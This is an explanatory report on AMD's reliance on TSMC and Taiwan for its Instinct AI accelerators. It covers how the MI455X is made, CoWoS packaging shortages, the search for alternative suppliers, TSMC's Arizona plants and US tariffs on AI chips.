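# AMD's dependence on TSMC and Taiwan for AI chips

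## How an Instinct accelerator is made and what TSMC supplies

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), based in Santa Clara, California, designs central processors (CPUs) for personal computers and servers, graphics processors (GPUs), and the chips in the PlayStation 5 and current Xbox consoles. It also sells Instinct accelerators, which do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, but AMD now has orders from several of the largest AI developers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, according to AMD's 2025 annual report to US regulators (*Form 10-K*). Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of the newest accelerator, the MI455X, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that data center products brought in a record $8.5 billion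 in the third quarter of 2026, 64% of AMD's revenue.

AMD owns no chip factories. It relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its leading products. TSMC is the largest of the foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 mm wide. Each wafer is then cut into separate pieces called dies. Each generation of the technology is called a process node and is named in nanometers (7 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm). Smaller numbers indicate newer nodes, but they no longer measure any particular part of a transistor.

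Chip designers leave manufacturing to foundries mostly because of the cost. A factory for the newest node costs tens of billions of dollars, and a foundry can spread that cost over many customers, none of whom could keep such a plant busy alone. The drawback is that customers have to wait their turn for capacity. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, and its newest capacity is rarely enough for everyone.

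### AMD's move out of manufacturing

AMD ran its own factories for about four decades. In 2008, short of cash, it agreed to move them into a new company co-owned with an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. That company began operating in 2009 as GlobalFoundries. AMD gave up its last shares in 2012 but kept buying most of its processors from GlobalFoundries, while TSMC made many of its graphics chips. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process, and AMD announced that TSMC would make all its 7 nm products. Several of those designs were already well advanced at TSMC. The Instinct MI60 accelerator, released late that year, was among the first of these products.

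### From design to rack: the MI455X

AMD launched the MI455X on July 23, 2026. It contains twelve logic dies and twelve stacks of memory. The logic dies are chiplets, small dies packaged together to work as a single chip.

AMD designs the chiplets, mainly in the United States with further engineering teams abroad. It splits the processor into chiplets to reduce the silicon lost to defects. If flaws fall at random on a wafer with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that have no flaws is roughly e^(−*AD*). At 0.1 flaws per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 90% of 1 cm² dies would be good, but only about 45% of 8 cm² dies. Using eight small dies instead of one large one therefore wastes far less silicon, provided the maker can find the bad dies before joining them to good ones. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes this as shifting the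 risk from the yield of chips to the yield of packaging. Chiplets also let AMD use the most expensive node only where speed matters.

TSMC's manufacturing process matters most in the eight compute dies, which do the arithmetic. TSMC makes them in Taiwan on N2, its 2 nm process. N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, which leak less current because the controlling electrode surrounds the channel on every side. AMD and Apple are among N2's lead customers, according to ServeTheHome, while Nvidia's competing Rubin generation stays on the 3 nm process N3P.

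TSMC makes the other four logic dies on N3P. Two are fabric and cache dies, which hold 192 MB of cache, the memory controllers, and the network that links the parts of the processor. The other two are I/O dies, which handle traffic to the host CPU and to other accelerators. After fabrication, each die gets a first electrical test from probes that touch it while it is still on the wafer. TSMC does this test for some AMD wafers, and AMD's packaging contractors, which assemble and test chips, do it for the rest.

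TSMC then stacks the dies, also in Taiwan, using a method called SoIC. It polishes the faces of two dies until they are almost perfectly flat, presses them together and heats them so that their copper pads fuse. Because this method uses no solder between the dies, many more connections fit in the same area. Four compute dies sit on each fabric and cache die, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. ServeTheHome notes that no Nvidia server GPU, including Rubin, is stacked this way.

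The memory comes from companies other than TSMC. An accelerator spends much of its time waiting for data, so its designers put stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the logic. The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM4, which AMD rates at 432 GB in total and 23.3 terabytes per second. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM in quantity.

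TSMC then joins the parts using CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which places logic and memory side by side on a dense connecting layer. That layer sits on a substrate, a small board that carries the wiring out to the server. Unlike ordinary packaging, this advanced packaging makes the joined parts behave almost as one chip. The older form, CoWoS-S, uses a single sheet of silicon under all the dies as the connecting layer. Lithography machines expose only about 26 by 33 mm at a time, so a sheet large enough for a modern accelerator is awkward to make. The MI455X uses CoWoS-L, which puts small silicon bridges only where neighboring dies meet. This packaging is also done in Taiwan, and AMD has to compete for capacity.

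The finished package goes through a final test. AMD's annual report names the companies that do such work, including Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), both Taiwanese, and two joint ventures with the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics. The report does not list which products each company handles, so it is unclear where the MI455X gets its final test.

The last step is to assemble the accelerators into a rack. Helios, AMD's rack-scale system, links 72 of them, up from eight in the previous generation, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*. The same rack holds AMD's "Venice" server CPUs, which TSMC also makes at 2 nm. AMD bought the server builder ZT Systems in March 2025, kept its designers, and in October sold the manufacturing side to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer. VectorShift's summary of AMD's third-quarter 2025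 results lists Sanmina as the lead manufacturing partner for Helios. OpenAI expects its first Helios racks to come online in the last quarter of 2026.

The manufacturing process has stayed much the same for three generations, though the chips themselves have changed. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* found SoIC bonding above a silicon CoWoS layer in the MI300X, and TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350* reports that its successor combines 3 nm and 6 nm dies.

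| | MI300X | MI350 series | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | December 2023 | June 2025 | July 2026 |
| Compute dies | eight, 5 nm | eight, 3 nm | eight, 2 nm |
| Dies beneath them | four, 6 nm | two, 6 nm | two, 3 nm |
| Separate I/O dies | none | none | two, 3 nm |
| Stacking | SoIC | SoIC | SoIC |
| Joining to memory | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |
| Memory | 192 GB HBM3 | 288 GB HBM3E | 432 GB HBM4 |

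In the two earlier generations, AMD put the supporting circuits on 6 nm, a mature process that didn't compete for TSMC's newest capacity. In the MI455X, every logic die needs a 2 nm or 3 nm wafer, and the 3 nm dies use the same process as Nvidia's Rubin. So AMD has gained a technical lead at 2 nm but is also more exposed to shortages at TSMC's two most sought-after nodes.

### Supplier risk in AMD's filings

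In the risk section of its annual report, AMD states that it relies on TSMC for all wafers for its CPU and GPU products at 7 nm and below. It names no second source for them.

AMD does not have long-term commitments from all its manufacturers. It buys many of their services by purchase order, which obliges the supplier to provide only the quantity in that order. AMD warns that these companies also work for its competitors and could give them priority, raise prices at short notice, demand large prepayments, or cut deliveries. It refers only to "some" suppliers without naming them, so these terms may not apply to TSMC. By contrast, AMD's contract with GlobalFoundries sets a minimum yearly capacity and fixes prices through 2026, but it covers 12 nm and 14 nm wafers, which no current accelerator uses.

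AMD says that if it stopped using a manufacturer, it might be unable to find another source for a given product in time, and shipments could be significantly delayed. It says even a planned transfer could lead to late products, lower yields or poorer performance.

AMD discusses Taiwan under general risks. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. In mild terms, AMD warns that "geopolitical changes between China and Taiwan" could disrupt the foundries, factories and subcontractors it uses there and materially harm deliveries. It does not estimate how long its inventory would last. In the same pages, it mentions the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan.

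AMD's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to June 27, 2026 reports inventories of $8.5 billion on that date, of which $5.3 billion was work in process, meaning chips between bare wafer and finished product. Since AMD has no factories, most of this work in process must have been in other companies' plants or on the way between them. A blockade would stop new supply and also strand the unfinished chips in Taiwan.

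### The parts of the chain outside Taiwan

AMD's accelerators depend more on Taiwan than one would guess from where most of its products are packaged. Two joint ventures with Tongfu do most of AMD's assembly, testing and packaging. They grew out of AMD's own plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, in which it sold Tongfu an 85% stake in 2016. That work covers all of AMD's products, most of which are ordinary processors that need no stacked dies or HBM. The most important step for an accelerator is joining logic to memory, and AMD's current designs require TSMC's own process for it.

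The ventures also expose AMD to action by the Chinese government. In the quarterly report, AMD warns about two regulations that China's State Council issued in 2026, Decrees No. 834 and No. 835. They widen the authorities' powers to investigate and restrict foreign companies that comply with other countries' export controls, as AMD must when it withholds its best accelerators from Chinese buyers. AMD lists supply chain disruption among the consequences. Sending work to Suzhou protects it from an earthquake in Taiwan, but a trade dispute between the United States and China could still interrupt it.

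HBM is the most valuable component that TSMC doesn't supply, but its production still depends partly on TSMC and Taiwan. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. In 2024, SK Hynix agreed to have TSMC make the logic die at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks. Samsung has its own foundry lines and can make that die without TSMC. AMD reports an industry-wide memory shortage, so a buyer cannot count on being able to switch between the three suppliers.

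GlobalFoundries supplies most of AMD's CPU and GPU wafers made on processes larger than 7 nm. TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry UMC make its programmable logic chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase. None of this production substitutes for 2 nm or 3 nm wafers.

### Why a finished design cannot simply move

AMD's engineers describe in code what a chip's circuits should do, and that description could in principle go to any foundry. But a factory needs a layout, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and AMD draws the layout for one process at one company.

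Each foundry sets thousands of its own design rules, such as how thin a wire may be, how close it may be to its neighbor, and which shapes the machines can print reliably. The foundry also supplies models of how its transistors behave and libraries of small ready-made circuits. None of this can be reused when a chip moves to another foundry. Software can rebuild much of the digital logic from the code, but engineers must then recheck the timing and power of the whole chip. The circuits that drive fast links and connect to HBM are harder to move because they depend on the electrical properties of the process, so engineers must largely redesign them. In the MI455X, those circuits fill much of the I/O dies and part of the fabric and cache dies.

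Stacking makes switching harder because a compute die from another foundry would have to match the pads of the TSMC die beneath it very precisely. Otherwise, AMD would have to move both dies and the bonding. AMD notes that packaging technology is typically proprietary to the manufacturer.

After a new layout is finished, the foundry makes a new set of masks, the stencils for each layer, and runs the first wafers. That alone takes several months at an advanced node. The first chips usually reveal faults, and fixing some of these requires another run through the factory. Yield starts low and improves as engineers trace the causes of defects. TSMC has built up this knowledge on AMD's designs, and a new foundry would lack it. Customers then test the new part in their own systems before they accept it, because a chip with the same functions can still differ in speed, heat and failure rate. AMD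 says this qualification can be lengthy, and that a product left out of the initial design of a customer's system is typically excluded until at least the next cycle.

Moving an accelerator to another foundry would take perhaps two to three years. Redesign and checking would need a year or more for a processor of this size, and first wafers, corrections and qualification perhaps another year. This is a rough estimate based on usual industry durations, not on a schedule from AMD. It also assumes that the other foundry has a comparable process and spare capacity, which is far from certain at 2 nm.

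AMD releases a new Instinct generation every year. If it began moving the MI455X to another foundry today, the chip would reach customers two or three generations late, so AMD would do better to design a later product for the second foundry from the start. It did something similar in 2018, when it could leave GlobalFoundries at 7 nm without losing years because its engineers had already done the design work for TSMC.

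## Competition for packaging capacity and AMD's other suppliers

In 2025, packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips more than logic wafers did. TSMC already made millions of advanced wafers for phones and computers, and an accelerator designer who needed more could try to outbid some of those buyers. TSMC's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had been small specialties before the AI boom, with few other customers to outbid. Their supply could grow only as fast as TSMC and the three memory makers added production lines.

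Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output (wafers at 3 nm to 5 nm).

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from these nodes by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up because TSMC has only about 90% of the market. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI took outside estimates for the end of each year, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month in 2023 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025, and assumed steady growth in between. The total came to 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. All three supply periods start before January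 2025, because a foundry makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI used each company's revenue and average prices to work out how many chips it sold. It added the chips that Nvidia and AMD held in inventory, then converted the totals into wafers and memory using die sizes, yields and the number of packages that fit on a wafer. Most of these inputs are estimates, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and took the median. The inventory estimate is weak for AMD because the company reports one inventory figure for all its products, and Epoch AI had to assume that accelerators' share of it matched the GPU share of revenue.

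The 90% figure for CoWoS is stronger evidence of a shortage than the 90% figure for HBM. For CoWoS, Epoch AI compared use with capacity, so a high figure means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it compared use with the value of the market. AI chips are the main use for HBM, so their share would be high even if memory makers had spare capacity. The evidence for a memory shortage comes more from buyers' reports than from this percentage.

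### The bottleneck in 2026

TSMC has expanded packaging quickly. Morgan Stanley's Asian technology team expects the company's CoWoS capacity to reach 130,000 wafers a month in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 in 2028, according to 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026). Demand has grown about as fast. The bank put worldwide CoWoS demand at 689,000 wafers in 2025, 1.39 million in 2026 and 2.69 million in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026).

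Growth on this scale also strains the supply of logic wafers. If the four designers' use of these wafers grew in proportion to CoWoS demand, their share of output would rise from 12% in 2025 to 47% by 2027. The real share should be lower because TSMC is also adding logic capacity, but AI companies can no longer get the wafers they need by taking a few percent of output from phone makers.

There are signs that this is already happening. In December 2026, Morgan Stanley cut its 2027 forecast for Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, partly because of competition for TSMC's 3 nm process (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*). AMD's MI455X depends on the same process. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei on October 6 that "we need more advanced wafer capacity" and that AMD was planning three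 to five years ahead (AsiaOne, 2026, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says*).

The older shortages persist. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cited a Commercial Times report that CoWoS-L, the version AMD's newest accelerator uses, remained in short supply. Morgan Stanley argued in April that the real constraints were HBM and substrates, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. The bottleneck seems to have widened since 2025 to include wafers and substrates, and more packaging capacity alone would probably no longer let AMD ship as much as it could sell.

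### AMD's share of CoWoS

Analysts expect AMD to use 130,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, about 9% of world demand, and 530,000 in 2027, about 20%. These figures come from Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*, which does not name the analysts. Its industry totals match Morgan Stanley's, and *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes a forecast of the same shift to that bank.

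| CoWoS demand, wafers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1.39 million | 2.69 million |
| Nvidia | about 745,000 | 1.2 million |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| AMD's "Venice" server CPUs | 50,000 | 270,000 |
| AMD's other products, mainly Instinct | 80,000 | 260,000 |

The table's Nvidia figure for 2026 is 53.4% of the industry total. DigiTimes had earlier estimated a higher figure, with Nvidia booking 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for the year, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. On either figure, Nvidia gets about six times as much capacity as AMD.

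Server CPUs account for 55% of AMD's expected growth. Demand for them has risen because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running many programs, need CPUs as well as accelerators. The amount left for accelerators still more than triples.

The 2027 numbers are uncertain, though. The analysts expect 1.25 million Venice processors in 2026 and 6.75 million in 2027, exactly 25 per wafer in both years. They evidently divided a sales forecast by 25 to get the wafer count, so the count is no more reliable than the forecast.

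TSMC cannot package all of these wafers. If its capacity climbs steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 200,000 a year later, it can package about 2 million wafers in 2027. With demand at 2.69 million, about a quarter would have to be packaged by other companies or not at all. AMD's 20% is a share of industry demand, so TSMC may give AMD more or less than 20% of its capacity.

### Promises to the AI labs

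AMD's largest customers have plans that run well beyond one year's supply. Meta and OpenAI each intend to deploy up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to the company's quarterly report for the period to June 27 (AMD, 2026). The first gigawatt of each deployment will use the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X. Anthropic's two gigawatts bring the total to as much as 14.

These are intentions, but AMD has given two of the customers a financial incentive to carry them out. OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, nearly a tenth of those outstanding, at one cent apiece. The rights take effect in stages as the customer buys GPUs and AMD's share price reaches set targets. None had taken effect by late June. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that at a share price of $600 the full warrant would be worth slightly more than the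 customer pays for the hardware.

The packaging that a gigawatt requires follows from two divisions:

accelerators = power ÷ power per accelerator

wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

If a Helios rack with 72 accelerators draws 250 kW, including its share of cooling, one gigawatt runs 4,000 racks with 288,000 accelerators. If the connecting layer under each accelerator is a square of about 4,700 square millimeters, 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, ten fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 90% of the packages work, each wafer yields nine accelerators, and a gigawatt needs 32,000 wafers. It also needs about 3.5 million stacks of HBM4. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, so the racks would cost $20 billion to $22 billion.

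The estimate depends most on the assumed power per rack. At 200 kW, the same gigawatt would take 40,000 wafers. Longport reported that Morgan Stanley expected OpenAI's hardware projects to consume about 953,000 CoWoS wafers over their lifetime. If those projects are the 26 gigawatts that OpenAI announced in 2025 with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, that is about 37,000 wafers per gigawatt, which falls between the two estimates.

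At 32,000 wafers per gigawatt, 14 gigawatts would take 448,000 wafers. That is more than five years' supply at the 80,000 wafers analysts estimate for AMD's accelerators in 2026, and many of those went to the older MI350 series. Negi (2026) reported in March that analysts expected only about 258,000 MI400-series accelerators to ship during the year. That is roughly 0.9 gigawatts, less than half of OpenAI's and Meta's first gigawatts combined.

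For 2027, by contrast, the analysts' forecast of 260,000 wafers is far more than AMD's plan would need. Kovar reported that the plan under discussion on AMD's November call with analysts was for roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments that year, which would take about 96,000 wafers. Mujtaba's *AMD’s Server CPU Revenue Set To Surge 80% This Year* reports a UBS estimate of nearly 1.9 million AMD AI GPUs by 2027, which also implies far more than 3 gigawatts if they all draw as much as an MI455X. That estimate may cover more than one year, however. Smaller accelerators, or chips packaged in 2027 for sale in 2028, could explain some of the gap. Even so, either the forecasts are too high or something other than packaging is holding AMD to 3 gigawatts.

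### What AMD has committed to buy

AMD had $30.3 billion of purchase commitments on June 27, 2026. OpenCapital's *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation* shows that these commitments rose from $8.25 billion to $25.66 billion in the year to the first quarter. The total covers wafers, substrates and components, but also rented cloud computing capacity and software and technology licenses. AMD does not say how much goes to each.

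Most of the money was due soon, with $17.4 billion owed in the second half of 2026 and only $5.5 billion in 2027. In November AMD forecast revenue growth of over 80% for 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). That implies sales of at least $94 billion and, at AMD's recent margins, production costs of around $42 billion. So in June AMD had committed to at most about an eighth of its 2027 production costs, which fits its practice of buying by purchase order. AMD has secured more supply since then, but the commitments bind it to buy and do not show how much its suppliers must deliver.

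In Taipei in October, Su said that AMD had raised its supply during 2026 and would "substantially increase" it in 2027. She also said that demand was still well above supply and that AMD was working with TSMC, packaging contractors and substrate makers to add capacity (凤凰网, *AMD苏姿丰密会台积电*, 2026). She met TSMC that day and then left for South Korea, as AMD was also trying to secure more memory.

### EFB and the Taiwan investment

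AMD's main way around the CoWoS shortage is a method it calls Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), which packaging contractors can do on their own lines, whereas CoWoS is TSMC's process. Like CoWoS-L, EFB uses silicon bridges, but it places them in a molded layer on top of an ordinary substrate. Copper pillars beside the bridges carry power and slower signals. AMD already used EFB in its MI200 series accelerators of 2021 to connect the GPU dies to HBM.

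In May 2026, AMD (2026) announced investments of more than $10 billion in Taiwanese suppliers. It is developing and qualifying a wafer-based form of EFB with ASE and SPIL, which belong to the same corporate group. It has already qualified a version made on rectangular panels with Powertech (PTI). A common type of panel, about 510 by 515 mm, has nearly four times the area of a wafer and loses a smaller share of it at the edges, which matters more as packages get bigger.

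The announcement also names three substrate makers, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. Morgan Stanley saw substrates as a constraint, so the money for them may matter as much as the money for packaging. AMD gives no timetable and no breakdown by company or between equipment, prepayments and shares. Su said in October that the plan was on schedule and that AMD had decided to raise the amount, but she gave no new total.

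Sources disagree about which products use EFB. The MI455X uses CoWoS-L. 凤凰网's *AMD展示最强AI加速器MI455X* (2026) attributes this to AMD's launch presentation, and Chips and Cheese reported the same from the event. Venice's packaging is less clear. AMD's May announcement names Venice in connection with EFB, but AI Gossip (2026), reposting media reports, says both chips use CoWoS-L, and the analysts count 270,000 CoWoS wafers for Venice in 2027.

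AMD's statement about its own product deserves more weight than a repost. The analysts may be using "CoWoS" to mean all packaging of this kind, which would also explain why their demand figure is so far above TSMC's capacity. AMD may use both methods for Venice. At least some of the processors should use EFB, but the proportion is unknown.

Every Venice processor that AMD moves to EFB could free CoWoS-L capacity for an accelerator, provided TSMC gives that capacity to AMD rather than Nvidia. According to DIGITIMES's *AMD deepens Taiwan supply chain ties with US$10B-plus push* (2026), people in the supply chain see the investment as AMD's search for alternatives because CoWoS capacity was tight and its access was limited.

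AMD is paying to expand other packaging suppliers in Taiwan, which makes it less dependent on TSMC for packaging. It still depends on TSMC for wafers, since TSMC makes the Venice dies. The expansion does not reduce AMD's dependence on Taiwan either, because a blockade that stopped TSMC's shipments would also stop those of ASE and Powertech.

TSMC may also send some of its CoWoS work to ASE. The Commercial Times report predicted that ASE would take some orders for the step that attaches dies to the connecting layer. That would add capacity, but the process would still be TSMC's and the work would probably stay in Taiwan.

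### Samsung and Intel as foundries

Only a second foundry for the logic dies would reduce AMD's dependence on both TSMC and Taiwan. Samsung is the more serious candidate. In March 2026, AMD and Samsung signed a memorandum of understanding on memory and computing technology that included plans to explore foundry work, but DIGITIMES's supply chain sources thought AMD mainly wanted more memory.

Samsung already makes programmable logic chips for AMD, but neither company has announced an order for a CPU or an Instinct accelerator, and their exploratory memorandum does not reserve any wafers. If an order came, Samsung could fill it in South Korea or Texas, but AMD would still need two to three years of redesign and testing to move between foundries. In the meantime, Samsung's HBM helps only with the memory shortage.

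A deal for Intel to make AMD's chips is still only a rumor. The news site Semafor reported in October 2025 that the two companies were in early talks, but AMD's annual report, filed a few months later, does not list Intel among its foundries. If Intel made its chips, AMD would have to share its designs and production plans with a direct rival in processors.

AMD could also use Intel only for packaging. Morgan Stanley counts EMIB-T, Intel's bridge-based method, among the three main forms of this kind of packaging in 2028, alongside TSMC's CoWoS and its panel-based successor. Intel has packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, so AMD could have accelerators assembled outside Taiwan without waiting for a second foundry. The dies would still have to come from TSMC, and AMD has announced no plan to use EMIB-T.

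## Production in Arizona and the effect of US tariffs

TSMC is moving some production out of Taiwan. Its plants in Phoenix, Arizona, use TSMC's processes, so AMD can have a chip made there without the two to three years of redesign that a move to Samsung or Intel would take. This would reduce AMD's dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. So far, AMD has announced plans to make only CPUs in Arizona.

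### What AMD makes in Arizona

In April 2025, AMD announced that it had tested fifth-generation EPYC server CPUs made at TSMC's first Arizona plant and confirmed that they worked as designed. Lisa Su told reporters in Taipei the next day that AMD was "ready to start production" (Lee, 2025, *AMD set to produce its CPU chip at TSMC plant in Arizona*).

There is less evidence of actual shipments. In July 2025, Su expected the first Arizona chips by the end of that year. TrendForce cited a Commercial Times report that TSMC had delivered a first batch for Apple, Nvidia and AMD. AMD has published no volumes, and in December 2026 it still described the EPYC chips as brought up and validated, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Some AMD chips from Arizona have probably reached customers, but the number isn't known outside the two companies.

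Production of the sixth generation, "Venice", in Arizona is only planned. AMD (2026) announced in May that TSMC was ramping up production of Venice on its 2 nm process in Taiwan, with "future plans" to do the same in Arizona. In December, AMD repeated that plan and added that it would use A14, TSMC's next process after the 2 nm family, in Arizona for later high-performance products, but gave no date for either.

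AMD has not announced any Instinct production in Arizona. In a March 2025 post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Su wrote that she looked forward to building more "AI chips here in America", but she named no product. A press report relayed by TrendForce mentioned the MI450 series alongside news of the Arizona plants but did not say the series would be made there.

Nvidia is further along than AMD in Arizona production. Marquez (2025) reported in *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* that TSMC was ramping up wafer production for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in Phoenix by October 2025. The first Arizona plant runs the 4 nm process that Blackwell uses. The compute dies in AMD's MI350 series and MI455X need 3 nm and 2 nm processes, respectively, so TSMC cannot currently make them in Arizona.

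### TSMC's schedule

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. It first promised $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The money should pay for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). At a groundbreaking ceremony on December 4, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that its commitment had not changed.

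The dates in the table come mainly from GeekRadar's account of TSMC's plans in December and, for equipment, from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

| Arizona plant | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4 nm) | running | since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 (3 nm) | equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | second half of 2027 |
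| Third | N2 (2 nm) and A16 | equipment due from September 2027 | by 2030 |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | site preparation in July 2026 | no date |
| Fifth | A14 planned for the wider site | groundbreaking in December 2026 | no date |
| First packaging plant | | early construction in 2026 | no date |

In January 2026, TSMC moved the planned start of production at the second plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for an earlier start, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

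The third plant matters most to AMD because both Venice and the MI455X's compute dies use 2 nm. If it takes about as long as the second plant to go from equipment installation to production, it could start production in the second half of 2028. Taiwanese law may prevent an earlier start because it restricts TSMC's use of its newest processes abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab*, TSMC should have A14 running in Taiwan by late 2028, which would free it to make enhanced 2 nm and A16 chips in the United States. By then, AMD's yearly release cycle will have replaced the MI455X twice, so any Instinct chip from the third plant will be a later design.

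Even when TSMC has finished all the plants it has announced, Arizona will hold only around 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond, according to the City of Phoenix. Most of the rest will be in Taiwan.

### Packaging

A die made in Arizona must still be joined to its memory before it can be used as an accelerator, and for now that happens in Asia. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported in July that every Blackwell die from Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging. In *AMD to Make High-Performance Chips at TSMC Arizona Next Year*, Culpium expected AMD's wafers to go there too until a local packaging plant opened.

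TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging contractor, both plan to package chips in Arizona. TSMC began early construction of its packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced which methods it will offer first, or when. Amkor agreed with TSMC in 2024 to bring CoWoS packaging to Arizona. It broke ground on a plant in nearby Peoria in October 2025 and expected to start production in early 2028.

Amkor's plant would not be enough for an accelerator like the MI455X, because the design also needs SoIC stacking, which the agreement with Amkor did not mention. Unless TSMC offers SoIC in Arizona too, dies from Phoenix would have to go to Taiwan for stacking, even if they came back to Peoria for the last step. HBM would still come largely from South Korea and Taiwan. Through at least 2027, more wafers from Phoenix will not enable AMD to make an accelerator without relying on Taiwan.

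### The cost of an Arizona chip

Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost AMD "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She thought a more resilient supply was worth the extra cost, a lesson she drew from the pandemic's chip shortages. She also said that Arizona's yields already matched Taiwan's, so a higher defect rate did not explain the extra cost.

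A TechInsights analysis found that the extra cost was near the lower end of Lisa Su's range. According to Thubron's summary in *AMD CEO Lisa Su says US-made TSMC chips cost up to 20%*, TSMC spends only about 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. American staff cost 200% more, but a modern plant is so automated that it needs few of them. Press reports in 2023 had put the premium at 30%.

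TechInsights' figure is an estimate of TSMC's cost of running a wafer through the plant, whereas Su's refers to what AMD pays, which includes TSMC's profit margin and whatever it charges to recover construction costs. TrendForce reported that analysts expected TSMC to raise prices by more than 10% at its American plants in 2026, compared with 3–5% for its wafers generally. Su's range is more than a year old, and AMD may now be paying more than that.

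### The January 2026 tariff

On January 14, 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain AI chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds. His proclamation, which the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) contains in full, took effect the next day. It covers a product only if it contains a logic chip that falls within one of two bands:

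- total processing performance (TPP) between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If a chip's speed varies with precision, the highest result counts. AMD rates the MI325X, a 2024 version of the MI300X with more and faster memory, at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 20,900 (1,307 × 16), and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. Both figures fall in the second band.

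The same calculation from AMD's published specifications puts its other accelerators outside both bands.

| Accelerator | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 25% duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI308 | below 4,800 | about 5,300 | no, TPP too low |
| MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | no, bandwidth too low |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes, unless exempt |
| MI355X | over 40,000 | 8,000 | no, both too high |
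| MI455X | over 100,000 | 23,300 | no, both too high |

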